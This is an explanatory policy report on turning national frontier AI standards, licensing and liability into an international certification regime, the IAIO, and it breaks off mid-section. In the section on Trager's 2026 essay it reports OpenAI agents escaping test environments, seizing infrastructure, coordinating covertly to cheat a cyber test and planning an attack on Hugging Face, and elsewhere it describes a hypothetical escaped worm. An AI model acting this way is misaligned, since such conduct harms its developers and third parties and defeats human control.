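# Extending standards, licensing and liability for frontier AI from national to global level

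## What standards, licences and liability do, and which of them states have

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can pose serious risks to public safety. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, and people in nearly every country use them. A government can regulate developers on its own territory but has little power over foreign ones, so researchers have asked how national rules could become international.

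*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes a detailed proposal for "the extension of a standards, licensing, and liability regime to the global level". An international organisation would certify states whose rules meet a common standard, and states could then refuse AI goods from uncertified states. Writers disagree about how far these legal instruments can be extended internationally. Others would keep regulation national, start with a few willing states, or create an international authority with stronger powers.

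A technical standard is a written, agreed specification of what a developer must do or what a system must achieve. A licence is official permission that a developer must have before starting an activity such as training or releasing a model. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to show that anyone was at fault.

### One release, from test to lawsuit

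Suppose a company called Corvane has trained a model, C5, that writes and repairs software unusually well, and wants to sell access to it. A standards committee has already agreed a specification for such models. To meet it, a developer must test before release whether its model can find and exploit security flaws without expert help. If the model scores above a set threshold, the developer must also screen its users and block certain requests. Corvane's engineers now know what care the public can expect of them, but they are not yet required to take it.

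Under a licensing regime, Corvane must send its test results to a regulator, whose staff compare them with the specification, perhaps rerun some of the tests, and then allow the release, refuse it or attach conditions. The main attraction of licensing is that this review happens before anyone has come to harm.

Eight months after the release, a criminal uses C5 to write a self-spreading program that wipes the records of a group of hospitals, and the hospitals sue. A US court would normally ask whether Corvane took reasonable care, and the specification matters again here. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that if a defendant has broken a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the breach as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Breaching an industry standard also counts strongly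 against the defendant, even if no statute requires the standard. So if Corvane skipped the exploit test, the hospitals' lawyers can cite the specification rather than teach a jury from scratch what a careful AI developer does. Complying with the specification would not guarantee Corvane's protection, since US courts usually treat obedience to regulation as necessary but not sufficient for escaping liability. Under strict liability, Corvane would be liable whether or not it had complied, once the hospitals had shown that C5 caused their loss.

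They might well fail to show it. A victim may never learn that an AI system had any part in an attack, let alone which one, and several companies may stand between the developer and the harm. Some courts might also excuse Corvane because they consider the criminal's act unforeseeable. Even a successful claim can't take more than a company has, so the threat of damages gives a developer no more reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it several times over than one that would bankrupt it once. For these reasons van der Merwe and his co-authors give liability a subsidiary role, and they would probably choose administrative regulation if forced to pick one. They still want both, because courts can judge conduct that no regulator thought to write a rule about, and an industry finds it harder to capture many courts than one agency.

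### Where the idea came from, and what counts as a licence

The modern case for licensing frontier models dates from July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was published. The paper lists 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) The definition includes models that only might be dangerous because most of the paper's precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. The paper concedes that this definition is too loose for a statute. Lawmakers have since relied on proxies, mainly the amount of computation used in training and the developer's revenue.

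The paper gives three reasons for regulation. Dangerous capabilities can appear in a model without warning. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use. And capabilities spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft. Within about a week of Meta's limited release of its LLaMA model to researchers in February 2023, users had posted its parameters on several websites. The paper proposed three building blocks for regulation: processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to secure compliance. These mechanisms range from self-certification, through after-the-fact enforcement by a supervisor, to licensing, which is the most demanding. Liability is not one of the building blocks, but Trager, who was also among the 24 authors, included it with standards and licensing in the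 formula he used a month later.

Anderljung and colleagues separate a licence to deploy from a licence to develop. The licence to deploy resembles drug regulation, where a company may sell a medicine only after proper testing. In the invented case above, Corvane needed only this kind. But a thief can steal a model before its release, and a company can use a model heavily in-house without ever selling it. In a hypothetical case from van der Merwe and co-authors' article, a company's researchers test a new model's abilities by prompting it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. A regulator who first hears of a model when its developer wants to release it would be too late to prevent such harms. Under a licence to develop, the company would have to show sound security and a risk assessment before training began. Such permissions are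 rarer, though the United States has some. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and submit to inspection.

The paper argued that only the highest-risk activities warrant licensing, that requiring licences for the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk justifies, and that premature rules could lock in poor tests or entrench the largest firms.

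Registration, notification and voluntary testing are milder than licensing but easily confused with it. With registration, a developer tells the state who it is. With notification, it tells the state about a particular model. With voluntary testing, officials examine a model with the developer's consent. Licensing differs from all three because it makes it unlawful for the developer to go ahead without official approval.

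### What is in force in December 2026

By that test very few states license frontier AI. The table gives the position for each instrument.

| | Standards for frontier developers | Permission before training or release | Liability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Voluntary company pledges; a classified test of cyber capability | None in law; voluntary access for government testers | No special statute |
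| United States, states | Disclosure and safety-framework laws: California now, New York and Illinois from January 2027 | None; large developers register in New York | Each state's general tort law |
| European Union | Statutory duties for general-purpose models, with a code of practice | None; developers notify the Commission of the most capable models | National law and EU product liability rules |
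| China | Binding rules and a national standard for public generative AI services | Security assessment and filing before public launch; none for training | General tort law in the Civil Code |
| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier AI | None; voluntary testing | General negligence and product liability law |

The main federal instrument in the United States is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' ability to conduct cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may offer the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The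 order states that nothing in its section on these models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. The president had little room to go further alone because, as Just Security pointed out, a compulsory permit would need a basis in an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

How voluntary the arrangement is in practice is disputed. Officials finished the detailed framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that they had not released it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders could not tell about it, including which models it covers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the government now licenses models in all but name.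 The Center is an advocacy organisation hostile to the administration, but some of its evidence comes from the companies. In June, two weeks after the Commerce Department had used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, OpenAI announced that its GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. This is not a licence in law, since the government only made a request and the order did not oblige OpenAI to agree. But it suggests that a developer may treat such a request as compulsory after seeing a rival lose access to its market.

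The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who has met it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. An unpublished standard is also harder to extend abroad, because a foreign regulator cannot adopt or compare a rule it has not seen.

The other federal measures are also voluntary. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time"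 to turn these promises into law. On 3 December CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported the first deadlines: an auditor by the end of the year and a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act, still a bill in Congress, would make similar duties law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that one of the bill's sponsors is redrafting it to override only less strict state laws.

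The only binding US statutes written for frontier developers are state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states that have them, California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework (a document explaining how they assess and reduce severe risks), protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Brookings says the law requires disclosure rather than restricting what models may be able to do. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds compulsory independent audits.

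New York also has the closest thing to an official list of frontier developers. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must register by 1 January. The state records who they are but does not approve their models. The penalties are not liability in the sense used here, because companies pay them to the state for breaking a rule, not to victims. California's earlier and stronger bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on computing providers and auditors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills emphasised transparency more and liability less, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

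The European Union has gone furthest by statute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier AI, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Act gave providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. It gave the European Commission power to fine providers from 2 August 2026. A code of practice sets out one way to meet the duties.

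Under the EU's AI Act, a provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it does not need a licence and may release the model without waiting for a reply. After release, the Commission can order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026.

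China comes closest to a real licence, though only for deployment. Since August 2023, under interim measures on generative AI, a company that offers the public a service able to influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials review the service and can hold it back, so in practice a public chatbot needs their acceptance before launch. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company could train a very capable model and run it internally without this permission. The assessments concentrate on training data and on what a service may say, including political content, so a foreign government worried about cyberattacks would learn little from a Chinese approval. The State Council put a general AI law on its legislative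 plan in 2023, but China has not yet enacted one.

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute, although the government said in July 2024 that it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The country's AI Security Institute tests leading models by agreement with their developers.

### How much there is to extend

In 2023 it was natural to speak of "extending" national rules for frontier AI to the global level. Trager, Kreps and Harack's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* started from the fact that many jurisdictions had begun to develop their own approaches, and OpenAI was openly asking for licences on powerful models. Domestic law has since developed roughly as the word "extending" implied for standards, but largely not for licensing and liability.

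Existing laws offer some basis for shared standards. CSIS found that all nine of the frameworks it compared require developers to adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. But these laws mostly require each developer to write its own framework and follow it, so legislators have agreed more on the procedure than on the level of safety it should reach. They also differ over which models and harms to cover. The US bills cover only catastrophes, while the EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

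China is the only jurisdiction in the table that requires developers to wait for official approval, a form of licensing that centres on content. All five jurisdictions have general liability law that a court could already apply to a frontier developer, but none has a liability statute written for frontier AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act excludes systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and that comparable exceptions recur across the countries it covers.

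An international scheme that started now would therefore have to either spread what states already have, mainly disclosure, risk assessment and incident reporting, or get states to create licences that most have so far declined to create at home. Licensing would be much harder, though perhaps less hopeless than it looked at the start of 2026. The US administration came to office opposed to AI regulation, yet within weeks of Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software flaws by itself, it was considering compulsory review before release. It settled for a voluntary scheme, but the episode suggests that one alarming model can quickly change a government's position.

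### How rules become international

The most formal route is a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but largely lets them choose how. It doesn't create a licence for frontier models or a common rule on who pays for harm.

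A summit declaration takes weeks or months to negotiate, while a treaty takes years, but a declaration creates no legal duty. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023. Twenty companies eventually signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit in May 2024, which include publishing a safety framework. That commitment now appears in the California and New York statutes and in the EU's code of practice, so a promise without legal force can still shape later laws. CSIS observes that the summits have since turned towards investment and adoption, in Paris in 2025 and India in 2026.

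International standards can acquire legal effect in many countries without a new treaty. Committees at organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write specifications that companies may adopt or ignore, but legislators can give them legal force. Members of the World Trade Organization have committed to using international standards as far as possible in domestic regulation, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, and EU product law has long left it to standards to define phrases like "sufficiently robust".

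Finally, legislatures can pass similar laws without a formal agreement, by copying one another. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are, so three US states may end up setting a national rule. Laws can also reach companies based elsewhere, as New York's act does by covering any model a developer deploys in the state, wherever its headquarters are. But copied laws diverge, and even within the United States, reporting deadlines already differ between 72 hours and 15 days. Copying also suits standards better than licences or liability. A specification works the same in any country that adopts it, while a licence saves a foreign regulator work only if that regulator trusts the issuer. A damages award against a company with no assets in the victim's country is worth little until a court elsewhere agrees to enforce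 it.

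## Certifying states instead of companies

In August 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed a certifying body, the International AI Organization (IAIO), as a way for states to trust one another's regulators. Through jurisdictional certification, it would assess a state's AI laws and regulators, not individual companies or models. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, and most of the others at universities and research institutes. No government has yet founded the IAIO.

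### Why national rules would fall short

A frontier model that goes online in one country can reach users in most others the same day. A thief can also copy the model's file exactly, and running the copy takes far less computing power than training the original. Someone could therefore misuse a model in a country that could never have built it, and the harm might occur in a third country. Trager and colleagues give the example of targeted phishing, and a worse one of a biological or chemical agent that someone designs with AI and releases far away.

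The industry is also international. By one count, 16 significant machine-learning systems in 2022 came from the United States, 8 from the United Kingdom, 3 from China and 9 from seven other countries. The supply chain for the specialised chips also crosses many borders. Because AI can be developed in several countries, governments can compete by offering looser rules. Companies under pressure from rivals spend less on safety, and a government that wants its own companies to win may relax its rules to help them. Other governments then relax theirs in a "race to the bottom".

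The prediction of that race rests on incentives, and the record since 2023 doesn't clearly support it. Within the United States, New York and Illinois have added duties that California lacks. But developers can't easily give up their customers in any of those states, and a government that fears losing a whole industry to a foreign rival has more reason to be lenient than those states do.

The paper argues that most parties have some interest in common rules. Large developers would rather build one product than adapt it to dozens of legal systems, and those that already face strict rules at home want their foreign competitors to face them too. Investors and the public might also turn against the whole industry after one bad failure anywhere, as happened to nuclear power after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. States without frontier developers want safety and better access to the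 technology. The common standard would be a minimum, mainly for threats to public safety, so states could still have different laws on matters such as privacy.

The proposal covers only civilian AI, meaning all AI except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. It treats military AI as an urgent problem too, but gives three reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, private companies were doing most of the advanced work; US firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Second, governments were already discussing civilian rules, so agreement looked feasible. Third, arms control is slow and often fails. The proposal also predicts that civilian rules will influence armed forces indirectly, since armies buy from civilian suppliers and inspectors could gain experience on civilian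 systems.

This boundary leaves a gap. Under the paper's definition, a company's general-purpose model would stay within the regime even if an army later bought access to it, but a model the army commissioned for itself would fall outside. A government could therefore shield a dangerous project by placing it under military command.

### From a common standard to a certificate

As a first step, before the IAIO existed, the leading AI regulators would share what they had learned and help other countries set up similar agencies. Trager and colleagues presumed that these regulators would soon be running domestic regimes of liability and of licensing, or something close to it. Most states have not created such licences, so the regulators would now have less to pass on than Trager and colleagues expected.

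The IAIO would then write minimum standards together with national regulators. Some would apply to AI companies and data centres, and others to the regulators themselves. Each state would put the standards into its own law, using whatever legal mechanism suited it, and the IAIO would audit the result.

Auditors would check whether a state had adopted the standards by statute and whether it could reliably enforce them. A country might copy the model law word for word and still fail because its regulator had no engineers. The precedent cited for the second check is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body against money laundering, which rates countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their legislation. A state that passed both checks would receive a certificate.

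The FATF is one of three models for the IAIO. The other two are United Nations agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which audit how governments oversee aviation and shipping. In forestry, by contrast, certifying bodies under the Forest Stewardship Council's scheme examine individual companies and their projects, and another body checks the certifiers.

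The authors prefer to assess governments partly because an international inspector inside a leading AI company could take its secrets abroad, and partly because a domestic regulator can act at once when a company breaks a rule. The imaginary developer Corvane would deal only with its own national regulator and might never meet an IAIO official. The IAIO would also not need treaty powers over anyone, because states would comply in order to trade.

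The drawback of this arrangement is that a certificate is only indirect evidence about a model. If Corvane's regulator overlooked a serious flaw in C5, the model would legally enter every certified market. The IAIO would learn of the mistake only if a later audit or an accident exposed it.

As an optional function, the IAIO could record who owns AI chips and where they are, using a unique identity number for each piece of hardware. Auditors could then check a government's reports against this register. If a state reported two large data centres but the register showed enough chips there for six, auditors would know to ask about the extra chips.

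### Trade as the means of enforcement

The IAIO could not fine anyone, but its certificates would matter because states would make them a condition of trade, an arrangement called conditional market access. Certified states would ban the import or sale of AI products unless every jurisdiction in the supply chain held a certificate. They could also refuse to export chips, other inputs and advanced models to uncertified states. Such exports would require a certificate, but a government could still refuse a certified state for other reasons, such as military rivalry. Exporting states would also agree not to undercut one another, so that a buyer refused by one could not turn to another.

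The import ban could reach very far. In their summary of the regime, Trager and colleagues propose that states require any AI involved in developing a product to have been trained in a certified jurisdiction. That clearly covers a car whose driving software contains a model from an uncertified country. Read literally, it also covers a chair whose designer once consulted such a model, which customs officers could not detect by inspecting the chair. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further to handle it. They also argue that trade law permits such restrictions.

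They then consider making the restrictions compulsory, so that a state could hold a certificate only if its own law barred trade with uncertified states. This is meant to solve an old problem with international agreements. A state that punishes a violator loses trade and goodwill, so each government would prefer another to go first, and often none does. If every member already has the ban in its law, the ban applies automatically once the offender loses its certificate. A government that wants to keep trading would have to change its law and put its own certificate at risk, or persuade the others to change the rules.

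This could hold a large group together and yet make it hard to start one, as a simple calculation shows. Let *a* be the yearly value to a state of AI trade with certified states, *b* the value of its trade with uncertified ones, and *c* the cost of the regulator and rules that a certificate requires. If the two groups don't trade with each other, a member gets *a* − *c* and an outsider gets *b*. Ignoring any gain in safety, a state is better off as a member when *a* − *c* > *b*. If *a* is 60, *b* is 30 and *c* is 10, membership is worth 50 and staying out is worth 30. If a market worth 25 to this state then leaves the group, the value of membership falls to 25 and the value of staying out rises to 55. The state then has good reason to leave too, and its departure would change the calculation for the others.

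The paper acknowledges both difficulties. It says the compulsory version would probably need more political will at the start, and warns that if a few key markets left, perhaps even one, others could follow. The regime would then shrink to its weaker form, in which governments may restrict trade but don't have to, if it survived at all. The mechanism would therefore be strongest against small states, which others can stop trading with at little economic cost, and weakest against the countries where most frontier developers work.

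### Three licences and one paragraph on liability

The IAIO could leave the content of its standards open for a time, but Trager and colleagues sketch one version in which each certified state would have to run three kinds of licence. Two of the suggested thresholds are numerical. One of these is for training compute, the amount of arithmetic needed to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

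| What needs the licence | Example threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and deploying a frontier model | More than 10^24 FLOP | Tell the regulator in advance about the training method, data and hardware; have the risks evaluated; protect the model against copying and harmful modification |
| An AI company | Trains models above a set amount of compute (no figure) | Show that its systems are secure; follow guidance on sharing models; document past compliance |
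| A data centre and its operator | More than 1,000 data-centre-quality chips | Serve no unlicensed company or project; account for all chips bought; report customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes |

The licences would support one another, because a company that tried to avoid the first two would still need somewhere to train its model, and a licensed data centre would have to turn it away. The paper also calls for regulators to be able to check that a project ran on the hardware its developer had declared.

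The two thresholds, 1,000 chips for a data centre and 10^24 operations for a model, are fairly consistent. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for good hardware in 2023, a thousand chips perform 4 × 10^17 a second and reach 10^24 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. So a data centre at the threshold could train a model at the threshold in about a month. But a centre with 900 chips would fall below the threshold and need only about three more days. The paper suggests that regulators look at total computing speed, and at whether neighbouring clusters could work together, so that an operator can't get under the threshold by splitting one centre into several.

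The compute threshold would also go out of date. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability tenfold, a developer could match last year's 10^24 model with a run of 10^23, which would need no licence. Someone would have to keep lowering the threshold, and to do that well they would need to know how efficient the best secret methods had become. The authors think regulators could estimate this without learning the methods themselves, by comparing training compute with the resulting models' test scores.

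If the IAIO required these licences from its first day, none of the United States, the European Union, China and the United Kingdom would clearly qualify. The founders would have to accept weaker substitutes or give themselves a grace period to pass the missing laws.

The paper devotes one paragraph to liability, which asks domestic legislators to create forms of liability that work alongside licensing. It notes that US tort and consumer-protection law has gaps, and that victims may struggle even to establish their right to sue. It proposes new statutes or rules that penalize violations of standards on development and release. Like the penalties in New York's act, these would not by themselves compensate anyone.

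Elsewhere they mention that regulators could harmonise their liability regimes, but they do not propose a common rule. They do not say whether a developer should be strictly liable, or whether one country's courts should enforce another's judgments. Under their sketch, the IAIO could certify a state whose courts gave foreign victims no remedy. The proposal therefore works out how to extend standards and licensing to the global level, but not liability.

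### Help for poorer states, and control of the organisation

A regulator able to test frontier models is expensive, and many countries could not staff one. Trager and colleagues would therefore let a state ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its territory. IAIO staff would do the technical work, while the state kept the power to fine a company or stop its project. The state would not have to pay to build an agency, update it as standards changed or protect the sensitive data it collected. Other states might also trust the result more. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, once head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who remarked that a lift inspected only by the building's owner would inspire less confidence.

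This service would be voluntary, but the authors mention a tougher option, in which some states would have to accept outside monitoring of their companies as a condition of trade. They expect this option to be controversial. It might also weaken the IAIO, because its certificate would be worth less if importers demanded further inspections.

The proposal leaves the IAIO's legal form open. A UN agency would have the widest legitimacy, but it would also be subject to disputes among the five permanent members of the Security Council, whose interests diverge more in AI than in aviation. The IAIO could instead be an independent non-profit like ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, or a partnership of governments, companies and charities like the vaccine alliance Gavi. The proposal's closing outline lists an independent non-profit. Private bodies can usually act faster, but governments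 that have no say in them complain, as they do about ICANN.

Seats on the governing board raise a similar difficulty. Powerful states may refuse to join if they can be outvoted, while weaker states may refuse to comply if they have no say. The IAEA reserves places on its board for the ten countries currently most advanced in nuclear technology. The paper suggests a similar rule for AI, so that influence would shift as capabilities spread. It also suggests seats for states with no frontier industry and for technical and civil-society experts. Other options it mentions are weighting votes by economic size and deciding by consensus, which in practice favours powerful states.

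They hoped governments would use a summit to agree on a timetable and settle the organisation's structure within six months. They cite as precedent the conference that created ICAO, where 52 governments negotiated for about a month and signed on 7 December 1944. Meanwhile, a smaller group of states could start on its own and admit others later.

### A certificate from application to lapse

Suppose the IAIO exists and Talvia, an invented middle-income country, wants to join. Talvia has one frontier developer, which makes software for reading medical scans, and two large data centres. Its parliament passes an act creating the three licences. The new regulator has nine employees, none of whom can properly test a model for dangerous capabilities, so Talvia asks the IAIO to monitor the developer on its behalf.

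The auditors start with the statute. It exempts universities, one of which plans to train a model above 10^24 FLOP, so the auditors ask for an amendment. They then check enforcement by comparing the data centres' reports with chip exporters' records. The smaller centre has declared 900 chips, just below the threshold, but has bought 1,400, and nobody at the regulator had noticed. The IAIO declines to certify Talvia because its enforcement is still inadequate, though its law is now adequate.

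Talvia fines the operator, makes it apply for a licence and hires four inspectors. The auditors return after eight months and find the records in order, so the IAIO issues a certificate. The medical developer can now sell throughout the certified group, and Talvia can buy advanced chips if the exporters have no other objection. Certified states must also enforce the scheme, so Talvia has to bar AI goods from an uncertified neighbour. Half its ministries use the neighbour's cheap translation service and have to replace it.

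Three years later, a new government halves the regulator's budget. To attract investment, it allows a foreign company to start a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP before anyone has read the company's licence application. The next audit uncovers this. Trager and colleagues set out no procedure for withdrawing a certificate, so suppose the IAIO gives Talvia six months to put things right, Talvia does nothing, and the certificate lapses.

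The other members' import bans now apply without any new decision by their governments. The medical developer has kept every rule, but it loses its foreign customers on the same day as the careless newcomer. That is unfair to the developer, but it also gives a law-abiding company a strong reason to lobby its government before the bans apply. Hospitals in certified countries lose software they rely on and will complain to their governments.

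It is also unclear what happens to models that the developer trained while Talvia was in good standing. The proposal would require products to use AI trained in a certified jurisdiction, but this could refer to Talvia's status when the model was trained or when the product is sold. A real organisation would need to settle this, and would probably also need an intermediate penalty like the FATF's "grey list", a less severe warning than its blacklist.

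### Trager's version of December 2026

Trager (2026) restated the proposal in a *Foreign Affairs* essay on 3 December 2026, as a response to a much more alarming year. The essay opens with an incident that spring, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments, took over part of the company's infrastructure and planned an attack on Hugging Face, the largest repository of AI models. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, published by Fortune (2026) and based on reports by OpenAI and two outside evaluators, describes how the agents used an improvised message board to work out how to pass a cyber test, including by cheating. More than 700 of them joined the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

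Trager sees little hope that the United States and China will soon sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, because each believes it must move faster than the other. He offers the standards body as the realistic short-term alternative. Its core is the same as in 2023: it would certify states, trade would be limited to those that qualify, and no international inspectors would work inside companies.

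His examples of what members might refuse to sell show that several countries have something to withhold. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines for printing chips, Germany makes the precision optics, South Korea makes the memory, and Japan and Taiwan make chip-making materials. The *Foreign Affairs* argument also includes rewards for states that comply. *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари* ("A 'grey list' for AI, as with money laundering"), a summary by the Bulgarian news site Actualno.com, lists access to advanced models, computing power and trade agreements.

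The examples of standards now fit the dangers of 2026 more closely. Trager suggests banning models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and requiring companies to accept monitoring and safety evaluations by third parties. He also proposes a rule on recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops the next generation of AI with minimal human involvement. States would have to ensure that it happened only under strict supervision and that someone could stop it. The three licences of 2023 would not be enough for this by themselves. A licence that depends on the size of a training run lets the regulator intervene before the run starts, but barely covers a system that keeps improving its successor through many smaller changes.

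He also wants the organisation to use data from the companies that supply computing power to frontier developers, and to draw on agreements under which leading developers share information directly. Under the 2023 sketch, data centres already had to report customers who trained frontier models, but mainly as a domestic licensing duty. In the new version, the data would help the international body check whether states were complying. Providers could analyse activity on their machines and report violations much as banks report suspicious transactions, according to Actualno.com. If every member state imposed the same duty, a provider would not fear losing customers to a rival that monitored them less closely.

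The claim that all this could be built within months depends largely on how the organisation would begin. The 2023 proposal listed several legal forms without choosing firmly between them. Trager now recommends a declaration by a summit or a meeting of ministers, which no parliament would have to ratify. The G7 created the FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, and the FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The AI organisation could start equally small, without recruiting inspectors. Its standards would be public, so it could check whether the United States required companies to report AI incidents by reading American laws and executive orders.

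Governments could probably found the organisation in months, but certifying any state would take longer, because members would first have to agree on standards and national parliaments would then have to pass them. Reading statutes would also not be enough, because the 2023 proposal covers enforcement as well as law. In the invented case above, Talvia's law was in order, but its regulator missed 500 chips. Some relevant rules, such as the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409, are also not public.

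The United States and China hold more than four-fifths of the world's computing power for AI, so the organisation would be strongest with both as members. Actualno.com reports that, to bring them in, Trager would give them permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, while still holding them to the rules. But if the same group decided whether a state had lost its certificate, either country could block a finding against itself. According to the essay, the organisation would be worth founding even without them, because American and Chinese companies would still want customers and supplies in the countries that joined. Trager nevertheless thinks both are likely to join if their trading partners do, and notes that President Trump said in November that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to introduce joint safeguards.

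He acknowledges that the regime would not verify compliance as thoroughly as nuclear arms control does, and that it could not stop a secret state programme unless governments also tracked chips and allowed on-site inspections. He presents the regime, together with a global register of computing power, as preparation for stricter measures and perhaps a later treaty-based organisation.

Some politicians already discuss parts of the idea. At a summit in Barbados in November, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that market access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders signed the call. Macron's proposal resembles conditional market access, but accepting principles is much easier than passing an audit.

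The G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027 may also offer a chance to issue the founding declaration. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes the leaders will agree a "compact" on common AI standards there, Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* reports, citing Politico. Few people know what form the compact would take, and Burnham would need the agreement of both China and a US administration that resists international regulation. Even if he gets it, the declaration would come almost a year after Trager's essay.

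## The case for keeping regulation national

The US administration, whose agreement Burnham needs, has publicly opposed international AI regulation since 2025. Its officials want each country to write its own rules. They argue, in part, that a single government can adopt a rule sooner than an international conference can, and can repeal a bad one without other countries' consent. Voters can also remove the people who wrote it. If countries try different rules, each can see which ones work. And a country that binds only itself does not have to worry that a rival will make the same promise and break it.

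Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the democratic argument to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said, and he urged other governments to do the same for their own people (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, worries more about rivals. He wrote that an AI regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026).

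Sacks was attacking a purely American agency, so his argument counts against strict national rules as well as international ones. If the problem is that the rules would not bind China, an agreement that did bind China would address it, provided someone could check compliance. China also already restricts its own AI developers by having officials review public chatbots before launch.

Events in 2026 partly support the argument that national governments can act faster. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and by 2 June Trump had signed an order on testing such models. But Congress passed no frontier AI statute in that time. The executive took the fast measures, partly through a framework that officials kept unpublished, so voters had little chance to judge them.

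### The administration's reasons

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House supported cooperation among "likeminded nations", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). It objected that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct with a cultural agenda it considered alien, or had let Chinese companies shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. At the UN that September, Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025).

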